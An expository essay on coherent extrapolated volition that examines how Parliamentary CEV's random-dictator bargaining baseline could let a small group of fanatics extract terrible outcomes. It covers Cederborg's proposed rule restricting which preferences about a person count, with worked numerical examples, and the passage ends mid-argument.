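# Restricting which preferences about a person count in coherent extrapolated volition

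## Coherent extrapolated volition and preferences about other people

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. An AI with this goal would do what people would want it to do if they knew more, thought better and knew themselves better, to the extent that those wishes agree. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as an alternative to giving a machine a fixed list of moral principles. Such a list may contain mistakes, and nobody would be able to correct them once a superintelligence was committed to following it.

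People have many wishes about other people, and some of those wishes are hostile. If an AI acts on everyone's wishes together, how it treats the hostile ones depends on how it combines billions of wishes into a single course of action.

### Extrapolating one person's wishes

Extrapolation means working out what a person would want with better knowledge, reasoning and self-knowledge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a 2016 entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example. A friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator, but you find only lemonade. You bring her the lemonade because you think she would have asked for it if she had known there was no orange juice.

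The simplest case is a person who changes her mind after learning facts she was missing. She might also change it after hearing arguments she has never considered, or after learning something about herself. Arbital illustrates both of these changes with wishes about other people. In one example, someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. In the other, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes she does it out of goodness. She drops the campaign after a printout of her own emotions shows a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

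Yudkowsky considers a case in which Fred decides to murder Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that Fred hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalization. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred were reduced, Fred would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

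This is reassuring about Fred, but the result depends on Fred's own ideals. A man who carefully examined his hatred and still endorsed it would keep it through the same procedure. Yudkowsky does include a filter, under which a person's volition should take into account only the desires that she would want it to take into account. But this gives Fred a say over which of his desires count and gives no say to Steve, whose life is at stake.

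### From one person to billions

If two people ask for juice and you can carry only one kind, you look for a kind they both like. Failing that, Arbital suggests picking a kind that one person likes and the other is lukewarm about, and using something like a coin flip to decide who gets their way. Better information would not remove the need for such a rule, because two people can know everything about juice and still want different kinds. With billions of people, "what humanity wants" is undefined until someone specifies how to combine individual wishes.

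The word "coherent" is a partial answer. If nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes include not being turned into paperclips by a runaway machine, the AI should prevent that, but if their extrapolated wishes about pizza toppings still differ widely, it should leave those alone. The glossary entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the word does not guarantee that anyone's volition is coherent. It means that the AI should act on the coherent parts and keep other options open.

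Agreement here is a matter of degree and isn't settled by majority vote. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity counters a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He also wanted an AI to need far more consensus to steer humanity into one particular future than to steer it away from one. Before finishing the paper, he had second thoughts about fixing these rules in advance, because a requirement for compromise is hard to remove once changing it also requires compromise. So the 2004 paper lists the factors that matter (how many people agree, how strongly, and how settled their views are) but gives no procedure for turning them into a decision.

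Leaving things alone works for preferences about pizza because each person can eat her own. It gives less guidance when people want incompatible things for the world they share, and the least when they disagree about how someone else should live.

The stakes are high because CEV is a goal for a Sovereign AI, one powerful enough to settle the future and acting on its own goal without further human orders. Arbital describes this as an "autonomous open-ended mission". For the same reason, Yudkowsky does not intend CEV for the first advanced AI. Even phrases like "know more" are hard to pin down, and he thinks it improbable that a project would get all of this right on its first attempt. He thinks a first system should carry out some limited task. Everyone on a project might agree in advance to make CEV the target for their second AI, once they know how to align a machine on a very complicated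 goal. The question of what an AI should do with hostile wishes would therefore remain even if CEV were implemented correctly.

### The parliament and its delegates

The most developed procedure for combining the wishes was first proposed for deciding what a single person should do if she does not know which moral theory is true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (2009), as a metaphor he and Toby Ord had come up with. Delegates represent each theory in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how probable the person finds it. They bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person follows the result. Someone who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism would live mostly selfishly, but might give some of her money to research on risks to human survival, because the utilitarian delegates would trade away nearly everything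 else to get that.

Bostrom added a trick to stop 51% of the delegates from controlling every decision. The delegates have to act as if the vote were settled by lot, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so they bargain as though even a small bloc could win. Without the delegates knowing it, the option with the most votes always wins, so no decision is actually left to chance.

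Newberry and Ord (2021) gave the idea its first full treatment more than a decade later, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, a diner named Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her hundred delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 hold that eating pork is forbidden. If Kira followed her most probable theory, she would order the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, at 50%. In the parliament, 60 delegates strongly want to remove the risk of pork, 10 of them object just as strongly to clams, and nobody objects strongly to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the curry would most plausibly win, although few delegates would rank it first.

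Arbital's entry adapts the parliamentary model to CEV by having delegates represent people instead of moral theories. The entry argues that this would let minorities such as vegans make sure the AI protects animals without having to seize control of it. They could use their limited influence on that one issue, and most other people would concede it because they would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence.

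Thomas Cederborg (2023) named this design Parliamentary CEV, or PCEV, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Each person is represented by a delegate inside the AI's calculation, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI does. A delegate's only job is to get the best result for the person she represents, judged by that person's extrapolated wishes. She cares about fairness exactly as much as that person does. Cederborg assumes that every delegate does this job perfectly, which sets aside all the difficulties of extrapolation and leaves only the question of what happens when the delegates negotiate and vote.

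A small case with invented numbers shows how the imagined lot shapes a deal. Ten neighbours share a plot of land. Nine want a football pitch and one wants a garden, and each of them values her own first choice at 10 and the other use at 0. Someone suggests a pitch with a garden along one edge, worth 9.5 to each of the nine and 6 to the gardener. In an ordinary majority vote the nine take their pitch and the gardener gets nothing. Under the imagined lot, a breakdown in the talks would mean a 90% chance of the pitch and a 10% chance of the garden:

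| | Expected value with no deal | Value of the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9.5 |
| The gardener | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 6 |

All ten do better with the compromise, so all ten delegates vote for it and it wins.

If the delegates make no deal and each votes for her own favourite outcome, drawing one ballot at random lets one randomly chosen delegate decide everything. This assumption about what happens without a deal is the random-dictator baseline. Newberry and Ord mention a related voting method called "Random Dictator" but find the name misleading for their own proposal, because the delegates bargain first and the winning ballot may well be for a compromise. This is a fair point about the outcome, but each delegate still compares every offer with the random draw, so a delegate whose favourite outcome is terrible for everyone else can get concessions for giving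 it up.

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online thread that tried to make the model precise, discusses other baselines. One commenter took the random draw to be the natural result of a failure to trade. Another suggested starting from the conduct of an ordinary decent person, who is kind to her family, tells white lies and does not murder. The thread also reports Bostrom's remark that delegates should not engage in blackmail, though he had not fully specified what kinds of pressure between delegates that would rule out.

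Cederborg keeps the imagined lottery in his account of PCEV because without it, any majority that voted together, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. He also has the delegates vote only once, on which successor AI to build. Separate votes can produce a cycle, as Newberry and Ord show with three equal groups. The first group ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

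### Wishes about other people

Kira's delegates, who argue about dinner, represent moral theories. A moral theory has no body or life to harm, so no delegate wants to see another's theory suffer. That changes when the delegates represent people, because people have wishes about each other, including wishes that others suffer.

A preference about a person is a wish whose content concerns what happens to, or what becomes of, a particular person or every member of a class. Four wishes give an idea of the range:

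- A mother wants her grown son to be healthy and to have friends.
- A man reads about a crime and wants the criminal, a stranger to him, to suffer for it.
- A woman wants her neighbour to stop drinking, although the drinking never disturbs her.
- A citizen wants nobody to have much more than anybody else.

The mother's wish and the man's are both about someone else's life, and both could be strong and survive any amount of reflection. The wish about the neighbour may come from kindness, distaste, or both. A preference for equality is harder to classify because it concerns a pattern across everyone rather than any particular person, yet satisfying it would change what particular people have.

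If an aggregate counts all of these preferences, the stranger's fate depends on a negotiation in which his own delegate is one among billions. If it counts none, it ignores the mother's care and the concern of anyone who wants help for people she will never meet, and so treats everyone as more selfish than they are. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry pointed out that many people have preferences about the world as well as about their own lives, and that from an altruistic point of view these are the ones that matter.

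The remaining option is to sort preferences into those that count and those that don't, and Yudkowsky was wary of it. He considered an AI that would extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred, and objected that judging compassion good and hatred bad is itself a human judgement, which the AI should extrapolate rather than the programmers making it beforehand. He refused to write in a bill of rights on similar grounds, guessing that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He acknowledged that without such restrictions, if only 20% of people turned out to care about fairness, the rest might vote for a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create minds and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

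Under Cederborg's proposed restriction rule, the AI counts a preference about a person only if it is concern for her wellbeing or she would approve of the AI's counting it. This way of sorting preferences depends much less on the programmers' moral taste, because it leaves most of the decision to the person the preference is about. For example, Steve would get a say over Fred's wishes about Steve.

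## How negotiation between delegates rewards the wish to harm

The bargaining rules that would let a few committed vegans protect animals would also help a few people who care intensely about making others suffer. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg described how such a group could get most of humanity's delegates to vote for a terrible outcome, even if every delegate does her job perfectly.

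### The fanatics and the heretics

In the thought experiment, a small number of fanatics think everyone else is a heretic and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. They want this because they believe that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell, not as a bluff to get a better deal, and they still want it after extrapolation.

Their favourite outcome is the maximum punishment, in which the AI uses all its ingenuity to hurt every heretic as badly as it can. They would give up a small chance of this for a large chance of some lesser punishment. If the fanatics are 1% of the population, the negotiation goes as follows:

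1. A fanatic's delegate has to act as if a ballot drawn at random will decide the vote. If all the fanatics' delegates vote for the maximum punishment, she expects a 1% chance of getting it. Unless someone makes her a better offer, voting for it is the best she can do for the person she represents.
2. A heretic's delegate has to act on the same assumption, so she also expects a 1% chance of the maximum punishment.
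3. She can only get rid of that chance by offering the fanatics something they like better. They will vote for the lesser punishment if most of the heretics' delegates vote for it too.
4. The maximum punishment is so bad that a 1% chance of it is worse for a heretic than the lesser punishment for certain. Her delegate agrees to the deal.
5. The lesser punishment gets the most votes, and the AI carries it out.

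The maximum punishment was never going to happen. If the heretics' delegates had all voted for a future without punishment, that future would have won with 99% of the vote. Instead, the people they represent suffer a lesser punishment, which the delegates accepted to avoid a risk that did not exist.

Keeping blackmail out of the parliament, as Bostrom wants, would not help here. A blackmailer threatens something he would rather not do, and he drops the threat if he knows nobody will give in. But the fanatics would vote for the maximum punishment even if nobody offered them anything.

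The lesser punishment can still be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10^15 new minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible. It then gives each mind the worst treatment that heretic can comprehend, for 10^15 subjective years. The heretics' delegates would accept even this if the AI could think of something far worse, because the difference between this outcome and the one the heretics want looks negligible compared with how much worse the maximum punishment would be.

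### Yudkowsky's arithmetic

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital entry, just below its passage about vegans, on people he calls "spoilants". These people want the reverse of what others want, or have wishes that happen to have that effect. They are dangerous if most other people's preferences have what he calls negative skew, meaning that an enemy can do a person far more harm than a friend could do her good with the same resources. In his example, the enemy can produce −100 units of value for her with the resources a friend would need to produce +1.

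Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and the other 99% want heaven for all. For an ordinary person, heaven is worth +1, hell is worth −100, and nothing at all is worth 0. If the delegates make no deal, the random draw is worth this much to her:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

A deal that leaves her with nothing is worth 0 to her, which is slightly better than −0.01. Her delegate would therefore vote to give the 1% all of the future's resources in exchange for their promise not to hurt her.

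More generally, let *p* be the fraction of people who want hell for the rest, and let *h* be how many times as bad hell is as heaven is good. The draw is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph* to an ordinary person, which is negative when *h* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *p* is 1%, the draw is negative only when hell is more than 99 times as bad as heaven is good, and Yudkowsky's ratio of 100 is just above that threshold.

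If *p* is 0.1%, the ratio has to be above 999. With a ratio of 100, the draw is worth 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, so an ordinary delegate would insist on keeping about nine tenths of what heaven is worth to her. With a ratio of 1,000, it is worth 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, and she would again settle for nothing. If fanatics are ten times rarer, hell has to be roughly ten times worse for them to get the same result.

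The same formula explains the lesser punishment. If 1% are fanatics and hell is 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the draw is worth 0.99 − 100 = −99.01. An ordinary delegate would then accept a guaranteed outcome worth −99, which is far worse than nothing but only about a hundredth as bad as hell. In general, a lesser punishment can be nearly *p* times as bad as the maximum one and still be acceptable.

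Yudkowsky's figures assume that any of the 99% would create a heaven that the rest of them would enjoy fully, but people disagree about paradise. If an ordinary person valued the others' ideal worlds at only 0.5 on average, the draw would be worth 0.495 − 1 = −0.505 to her, and a hell 50 times as bad as her own heaven is good would be enough to make it negative.

### What the fanatics can actually get

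These numbers are the least that an ordinary delegate will accept. They don't determine what she ends up with or guarantee that there will be a deal.

A fanatic whose values are the exact reverse of an ordinary person's gives a value of +100 to whatever is worth −100 to her. The random draw is worth −0.01 to her and +0.01 to him. Any deal she prefers to the draw is worse than the draw for him, so he turns it down. His delegate votes for hell and the other 99% vote for heaven, so heaven wins and a pure spoilant like him gets nothing out of the parliament.

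The danger comes from fanatics who would accept a lesser punishment, or something else instead. Cederborg assumes that his fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of the lesser one. This is reasonable, because someone who thinks sinners should burn may care a great deal that they are punished but not very much how severely.

When a deal is possible, there are usually many that both sides prefer to the draw. Suppose a fanatic values hell for everyone else at 1, the ordinary heaven at 0, and having all the future's resources used her way, without hurting anyone, at 0.9. Suppose also that, for everyone, the value of a share of the resources is proportional to its size. The draw gives her a 1% chance of hell, worth 0.01, so she gains from any deal that gives the fanatics more than about 1.1% of the resources. In Yudkowsky's example, the ordinary people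 gain from any deal, including one that gives the fanatics everything. The fanatics might therefore end up with 2% of the resources or 100% of them, and the baseline alone doesn't determine which.

To pick one deal, we need to assume how the two sides split the gain. Economists often use John Nash's rule, which selects the deal with the largest product of everyone's gains over having no deal. Under this rule, the fanatics get about 2% of the resources if each person counts separately, and about half if all the fanatics count as one party and everyone else as another.

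Yudkowsky wrote that the 1% "can steal the entire future". This would be true if they could hold out until the ordinary delegates settled for the least they would accept. It doesn't follow from the baseline alone when hell is only 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Under Nash's rule, again counting each person separately, the fanatics get about 11% of the resources when hell is 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, and all the resources when it is 10,000 times as bad. Their share grows only because hell would hurt everyone else more, since their number and the strength of their wish for it stay the same.

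### Why worse wishes win more

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) gives the example of Bill, who believes that every other human deserves to suffer. Bill's delegate will vote for this unless Bill gets something in return. The more serious the harm he wants the AI to inflict on everyone, the more he can ask for.

A reader of Cederborg's first post suggested a smaller example to make this clearer, with five people, two goods (cake and spanking) and one sadist. In one possible version, with numbers added, four of the five want to share a cake, and each values her share at 1. The fifth wants something else, but he would accept cake instead. Without a deal, each of the four expects a 4/5 chance of her share and a 1/5 chance of whatever the fifth person wants.

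| What the fifth person wants | Value of no deal to each of the four | The most she would give up |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cake for himself | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | A fifth of her share |
| A light spanking for the others (−1) | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | Two fifths of her share |
| A hard spanking (−4) | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | Her whole share |
| A brutal spanking (−10) | 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 | Her whole share, and she would take a light spanking as well |

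Under a random-dictator baseline, a person gains more by wanting to hurt people than by wanting their things. The fifth person has one vote out of five in every row. If merely greedy, that person can get a little extra cake. A sadist can get more, and the most brutal one can get all the cake and still spank people.

Cederborg makes the same point about animal rights. He imagines two activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose the suffering of any sentient being. Todd means exactly that. Jeff wants other people to have the right morality, and he assumes they would protect animals if they knew the facts. But some people would still choose to eat meat after learning all about factory farming and thinking it over. When Jeff finds this out, he decides they are bad people and that an ethical AI would punish them.

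In a debate, nobody can tell Todd and Jeff apart, and Cederborg thinks it is only fair to treat both as if they were Todd. But the delegates know exactly what each of them wants. If Todd's ballot came up in the imagined draw, most people would lose access to meat, so their delegates would concede a little to avoid that. They would concede a great deal to avoid Jeff's ballot, because people would then face whatever punishment he thinks they deserve. Cederborg concludes that one Jeff could have far more power than a large number of Todds.

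So even if nearly everyone in a movement were like Todd, the few like Jeff would have most of its influence. Cederborg also expects the negotiation to focus on whichever issues attract people like Jeff, and he doubts that people's views on animals would much affect the result. He chose animal rights only because the texts that introduced the design had used it as an example, and he says that current animal rights movements don't seem especially prone to this sort of hatred.

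Negotiation can reward hatred even if nobody gets hurt. Cederborg also describes a man who wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in return for a bonus, such as extra resources or an above-average say over distant galaxies. The more severe the punishment he wants, the larger his bonus.

A deal can also turn the heretics against each other. In another of Cederborg's variants, half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics offer to spare them if they convert and vote for an outcome in which the AI hurts those who refuse as much as possible, within some agreed limits. Accepting is the only way for a willing heretic to remove the risk that a powerful AI will devote itself to hurting her. The willing heretics accept, and together with the fanatics they make up just over half of the vote.

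### Whether such hatred would survive reflection

This matters only if some people would still want to hurt others after extrapolation. Perhaps nobody would. Fred gave up his plan to murder Steve once he understood his hatred, and people who want eternal torture for heretics may be just as confused.

Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that this kind of malice is rare. He thinks that rulers commit most of their cruelties to stay in power, by crushing rivals and buying off allies, and that they would have little reason to go on if their position were secure. They also have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty shared with most of humanity. His best guess is that the vast majority of people, including most of those we call evil, would want to fill the future with flourishing beings, though he doesn't claim that everyone's values would converge.

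Habryka takes revenge more seriously, but he thinks it usually has limits. A man who hates Bob might torture him forever, which would be terrible for Bob but would leave the rest of the universe alone. To do damage on a larger scale, the man would have to create trillions of copies of Bob to torture, and Habryka thinks few people would want that. In the parliament, too, a wish to hurt Bob makes the random draw worse only for Bob and the people who care about him, so someone would have to want to hurt most of humanity to put pressure on most of its delegates.

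One commenter on Habryka's post was less hopeful about religious zealots. A zealot might want hell to exist because he thinks God wants it, and would stop wanting it if he learned there was no God. But hell may also have become part of his idea of a just world, in which case the wish could survive the loss of his faith. Habryka replied to a similar worry that nearly everyone with an intact mind would end up preferring true beliefs to false ones. This reply addresses the first kind of zealot but does little about the second, who needn't be mistaken about any fact.

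The order in which a person changes may also matter. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a response to Habryka, asks what would happen if Hitler gained perfect knowledge and the power to alter his own mind. If the knowledge came first, he might learn that Jews had not caused what he blamed them for, and give up his antisemitism. But if he could alter his mind first, he might make his hatred permanent before new facts could weaken it. A commenter objected that CEV is supposed to consider all possible paths and act on what they have in common. This would prevent one arbitrary order of changes from deciding the outcome, but the commenter admitted that it leaves open how to weigh paths with opposite results.

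The response gives a very rough estimate that somewhere between 5% and 50% of people would still value the suffering of others. Commenters gave lower figures. One thought that around 1% of people have more sadism than empathy once they are no longer under pressure, and another thought that fewer than 5% would want large-scale suffering on reflection. All these figures are guesses made without data.

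Even the optimistic guesses aren't very reassuring about the parliament. Habryka asked what would happen if one particular person decided the future, and if malice is rare, that person would probably be fine. But PCEV includes everybody, so it is certain to include the rare exceptions. If 1% of people would still want to hurt everyone else, that is already the share in Yudkowsky's example. Extrapolation would have to remove the hatred from almost everyone to remove the advantage it brings.

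### Rare fanatics, limited harms and tougher minds

The fanatics might still be too rare to matter. Cederborg wrote of a "tiny number" of them but didn't mean a negligible number, and he later gave one in a hundred and one in a thousand as examples. If only one person in a million were a fanatic, hell would have to be about a million times as bad as heaven is good before ordinary delegates would accept getting nothing. Cederborg and one of his critics disagreed mainly about how bad things can get for a person, which determines whether such a hell is possible.

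The critic argued that human preferences are bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for a person. Cederborg's lesser punishment is so awful that it should already be close to that limit. The maximum punishment would then be hardly any worse, so nobody would accept the lesser punishment for certain just to avoid a small chance of the maximum one.

Cederborg agreed that the delegates would reject the lesser punishment if it were close to the floor, but he doesn't think it would be. The lesser punishment contains only horrors that the heretic can comprehend, while an AI trying to inflict the maximum punishment could use horrors that no human could think of. He compares this to a war between two equally clever AIs, one of which may use only strategies that a human can understand. He would expect the restricted AI to lose even if it started with many more tanks.

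It is hard to say who is right about the floor, but the parliament has a problem either way. Yudkowsky's example has a floor of −100, yet his ordinary delegates would still settle for nothing. A floor rules out the most extreme deals but allows milder ones. It works much better if fanatics are also very rare. With a floor of −100 and one fanatic in a million, the draw is worth about 0.9999, so an ordinary delegate would give up at most a ten-thousandth of what heaven is worth to her. The critic thought the design of PCEV was probably wrong even with bounded preferences, because nobody should gain by trying to harm others.

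He also called the thought experiment a kind of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that handing it over seems worthwhile even if there is only a minuscule chance he is telling the truth. Most people think something is wrong with this reasoning. Cederborg replied that people don't normally use the term for chances like one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand. People routinely take chances of that size seriously, for example when they insure their houses. However, the comparison seems fair if there is no floor, because the parliament would then also give in to one fanatic in a billion if he wanted a bad enough outcome.

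Another hope is that future minds won't suffer so intensely. Evolution seems to have made the worst pain much stronger than the greatest pleasure, but people who could redesign their minds might make the two equal. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, and 1% of people were fanatics, the draw would be worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 times as much as heaven to an ordinary person. Her delegate would give up at most the remaining 2% to avoid the draw, so the fanatics would have little bargaining power.

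Giving people minds that suffer less would remove the fanatics' advantage only if even a dictator could not undo the change. The draw depends on how people would suffer in a world that a fanatic controls, and a fanatic who wanted to hurt people as much as possible would not let them keep such minds. Even in Cederborg's lesser punishment, the AI creates new minds to torture them.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

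Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that the problem is "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He wrote in his note on Arbital that people who can't reliably see this aren't smart enough to implement CEV, and that he might be one of them. He added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV anyway, even with a very long time to think about it.

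Yudkowsky rejected one starting point for the negotiation. He didn't propose another in the note, and he didn't say that an AI should ignore hostile wishes or give people a say over the wishes that others have about them. Someone could accept all his arithmetic and still want every wish to count, as long as the delegates bargained from a different starting point.

Cederborg thinks the underlying problem is that Steve has no meaningful influence in PCEV over which wishes about him the AI adopts, because billions of other people dominate that decision, as they dominate every other. A different baseline might change which of those people get their way, but Steve would still have no real say. Cederborg's restriction rule therefore leaves the imagined lottery in place and removes the fanatics' wishes about the heretics before the negotiation begins.

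## The restriction rule and its effect on the negotiation

Cederborg states his rule for a single person, Steve, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. If a preference is about Steve, the AI takes it into account only if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. The preference "counts as concern for the well being of Steve" (the wellbeing clause).
2. Steve "would approve" of the AI's taking it into account (the approval clause).

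The same rule applies to everyone whose wishes the AI draws on, so it gives Steve no advantage over Fred. If Steve learns that Fred wanted to murder him and wants Fred to suffer for it, the AI ignores Steve's wish unless Fred would approve of counting it. Adding some version of this rule to PCEV, without changing the negotiation itself, produces what Cederborg calls Modified PCEV, or MPCEV.

Because the word "or" joins the two clauses, a preference needs to pass only one of them:

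| Wish about Steve | Concern for his wellbeing? | Would he approve? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| His mother wants him to recover from an illness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| His sister wants him to stop smoking, and he wishes she would drop it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A chess rival wants to beat him, and he enjoys the rivalry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fred wants him dead | No | No | No |

As the rule stands, Steve can exclude Fred's wish but not his sister's. If the rule used "and" instead of "or", only the mother's wish would still count.

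Read literally, the rule also covers Steve's wishes about himself. It then works much like Yudkowsky's filter on a person's own desires, but lets Steve apply a similar test to what other people want for him.

Cederborg uses the rule to show that the trouble with PCEV comes from PCEV itself and not from the mere existence of fanatics. For that he needed only one alternative that handles the same fanatics better, and he doesn't present the rule as a finished design. He thinks it points to a large space of such alternatives. He argues that almost any common-sense reading of "about", "concern" and "approve" will remove the threat, and that only very convoluted definitions would bring it back. Anyone building MPCEV would still have to settle a good deal that he leaves open, starting with what happens to a wish once the rule excludes it.

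### Deleting a wish or forbidding an outcome

The AI could delete the excluded wishes from each delegate's goals before the negotiation starts, or it could leave the goals as they are and forbid the delegates to vote for any outcome that serves an excluded wish. These two methods can give different results.

Nine of the ten neighbours who share a plot of land want a football pitch, and the tenth, Steve, wants a garden. Fred, one of the nine, likes football as much as the others do, but he would also enjoy seeing Steve with no garden at all, which adds 5 to the value he puts on a full pitch.

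| | Full pitch | Pitch with a garden along one edge | Garden only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other eight players | 10 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Fred, with his spite | 15 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Fred, without his spite | 10 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Steve | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Without the restriction rule, Fred's delegate expects 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 from the random draw and turns down the compromise. If the AI deletes his spite, she expects only 9 and accepts the compromise, so all ten delegates agree on a pitch with a garden along one edge.

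If the AI forbids outcomes that serve Fred's spite, nobody may vote for a full pitch, even though eight of the players want it only for the football. The nine would now vote for the compromise if the talks failed, so the draw is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 to Steve, up from 1. Since the compromise is worth only 6 to him, his delegate can turn it down and hold out for a wider garden. Fred's dislike of Steve therefore strengthens Steve's bargaining position and leaves the eight other players worse off.

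Forbidding every outcome that serves a hostile wish becomes unworkable with billions of people. One of Steve's enemies might want him driven out of his town while another wants him stuck there for life. An AI that had to avoid serving either wish could neither let him leave nor let him stay. The designers could limit the ban to outcomes nobody would choose without a hostile motive, but the AI would then have to work out what people would choose if it deleted their hostile wishes. Deletion also better fits Cederborg's description, in which the AI ignores an excluded preference.

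Deletion is also difficult, because preferences don't always come in separate parts. The split of Fred's 15 into 10 for football and 5 for spite is an assumption of the example. Delegates compare whole futures, and a fanatic may love his temple partly because it keeps heretics out. To delete his hostility, the AI has to work out how he would rank those futures if he didn't care what happened to heretics, and there may be more than one reasonable answer.

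The restriction might leave some people with no wishes at all. Their delegates would be indifferent between all possible futures and would give their votes to anyone who asked. If nobody asked for such a vote, the rules would have to specify what happens to it, since an indifferent delegate has no reason to avoid even hell. Having the delegate abstain seems safest.

### The 1% case without the threat

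With Yudkowsky's figures (heaven is worth +1, hell is worth −100, and 1% of people want hell for the rest), the random draw was worth an expected −0.01 to an ordinary person.

Suppose the AI deletes the wish for hell. The fanatics still have other wishes, perhaps for temples and for resources to run them. Suppose also that a fanatic who won the draw would now use everything for her own purposes and leave the others with nothing. The draw is then worth this much to an ordinary person:

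0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Her delegate will refuse any deal worth less than 0.99, so the fanatics can take at most 1% of what heaven is worth to her. With a fraction *p* of fanatics, the draw is worth 1 − *p* and no longer depends on how bad hell is. If hell were 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the same change would raise the value of the draw from −99.01 to 0.99. Ordinary delegates would no longer have reason to accept the lesser punishment.

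The rule also narrows the range of possible deals. Suppose, as before, that the value of a share of the resources is proportional to its size and that a fanatic values having all of them at 0.9. The draw now gives her a 1% chance of getting them all, which is worth 0.009, so she wants at least 1% of the resources for certain. The ordinary delegates will give up at most 1%. The only deal that both sides accept gives the fanatics exactly 1%, which matches their share of the population. Before the rule, a deal could have given them anything from about 1.1% of the resources to all of them.

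The sadist who wants to spank his neighbours loses his advantage in the same way. Once the AI deletes that wish, only his desire for cake remains, so he can get no more than a greedy person could.

All of this assumes that the AI recognises the fanatics' wish as a preference about the heretics. In a comment on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg describes a man who would say he only wants an ethical AI to decide the world's fate, and who thinks an AI that spares heretics is unethical. If the AI treats this as a preference about AI ethics rather than about the heretics, the threat remains. The calculation therefore needs a workable way to tell when a preference is about a person.

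### Harm by indifference

The 0 in the calculation is also an assumption. Deleting a fanatic's hatred leaves her delegate indifferent to what happens to heretics, so the delegate would accept any amount of their suffering if it helped even slightly with something else the fanatic wants.

If the fanatic wants to cover every planet with temples, she might kill everyone in the way. If they die quickly, an ordinary person gets roughly nothing from the future, so the 0 is about right. The 0 is too high if people are useful to the project, for example as builders who may work faster when terrified.

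| What the fanatics' remaining wishes would do to an ordinary person | Value of the draw to her |
|---|---|
| Leave her with nothing (0) | 0.99 |
| Harm her somewhat (−10) | 0.89 |
| Harm her very badly (−99) | 0 |
| Harm her as much as hell would (−100) | −0.01 |

The last two rows seem unlikely. Hell is so bad because an AI devotes all its ingenuity to making it bad, whereas terror on a building site would be limited to what helps get the temples built. But even the second row gives the temple builders some leverage. An ordinary delegate would give up as much as 11% of what heaven is worth to avoid the draw, compared with 1% if the temples did no harm beyond using up resources. People would no longer gain influence by wanting to hurt others, but they would still gain some by wanting other things whose pursuit hurts people.

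The 0.99 in the calculation also depends on kindness. It is based on the assumption that the other 99% would each create a heaven that is good for people in general, and most of them would do so because they wish other people well. Under the two clauses, those wishes still count. A rule that deleted every preference about anyone else would make all the delegates as indifferent as the temple builder's delegate. An ordinary person would then have little to hope for if anyone else won the draw.

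Cederborg applies the rule only to people whose wishes the AI draws on, so it also fails to protect minds that the AI creates later. The rule still excludes the lesser punishment, which tortures new minds in order to hurt particular heretics. But as he words it, the rule would not exclude a wish simply to fill a planet with new minds that suffer. A design could extend the protection to new minds, but the designers would then have to decide how an AI finds out what a mind that doesn't exist yet would approve of.

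### Why Cederborg thinks a say is necessary

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg calls the influence that Steve lacks in PCEV "Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence" (SPADI). A design has SPADI if it gives each person a meaningful say in which preferences about her the AI adopts. The restriction rule is one way to provide it. Cederborg accepts that it will often be unclear whether a design has SPADI, but PCEV clearly lacks it.

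He argues that almost anyone should insist on this feature. His argument takes the point of view of Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over the project:

1. A superintelligence would be very good at bringing about whatever it wants for Steve, even while it pursues other goals and works under various constraints.
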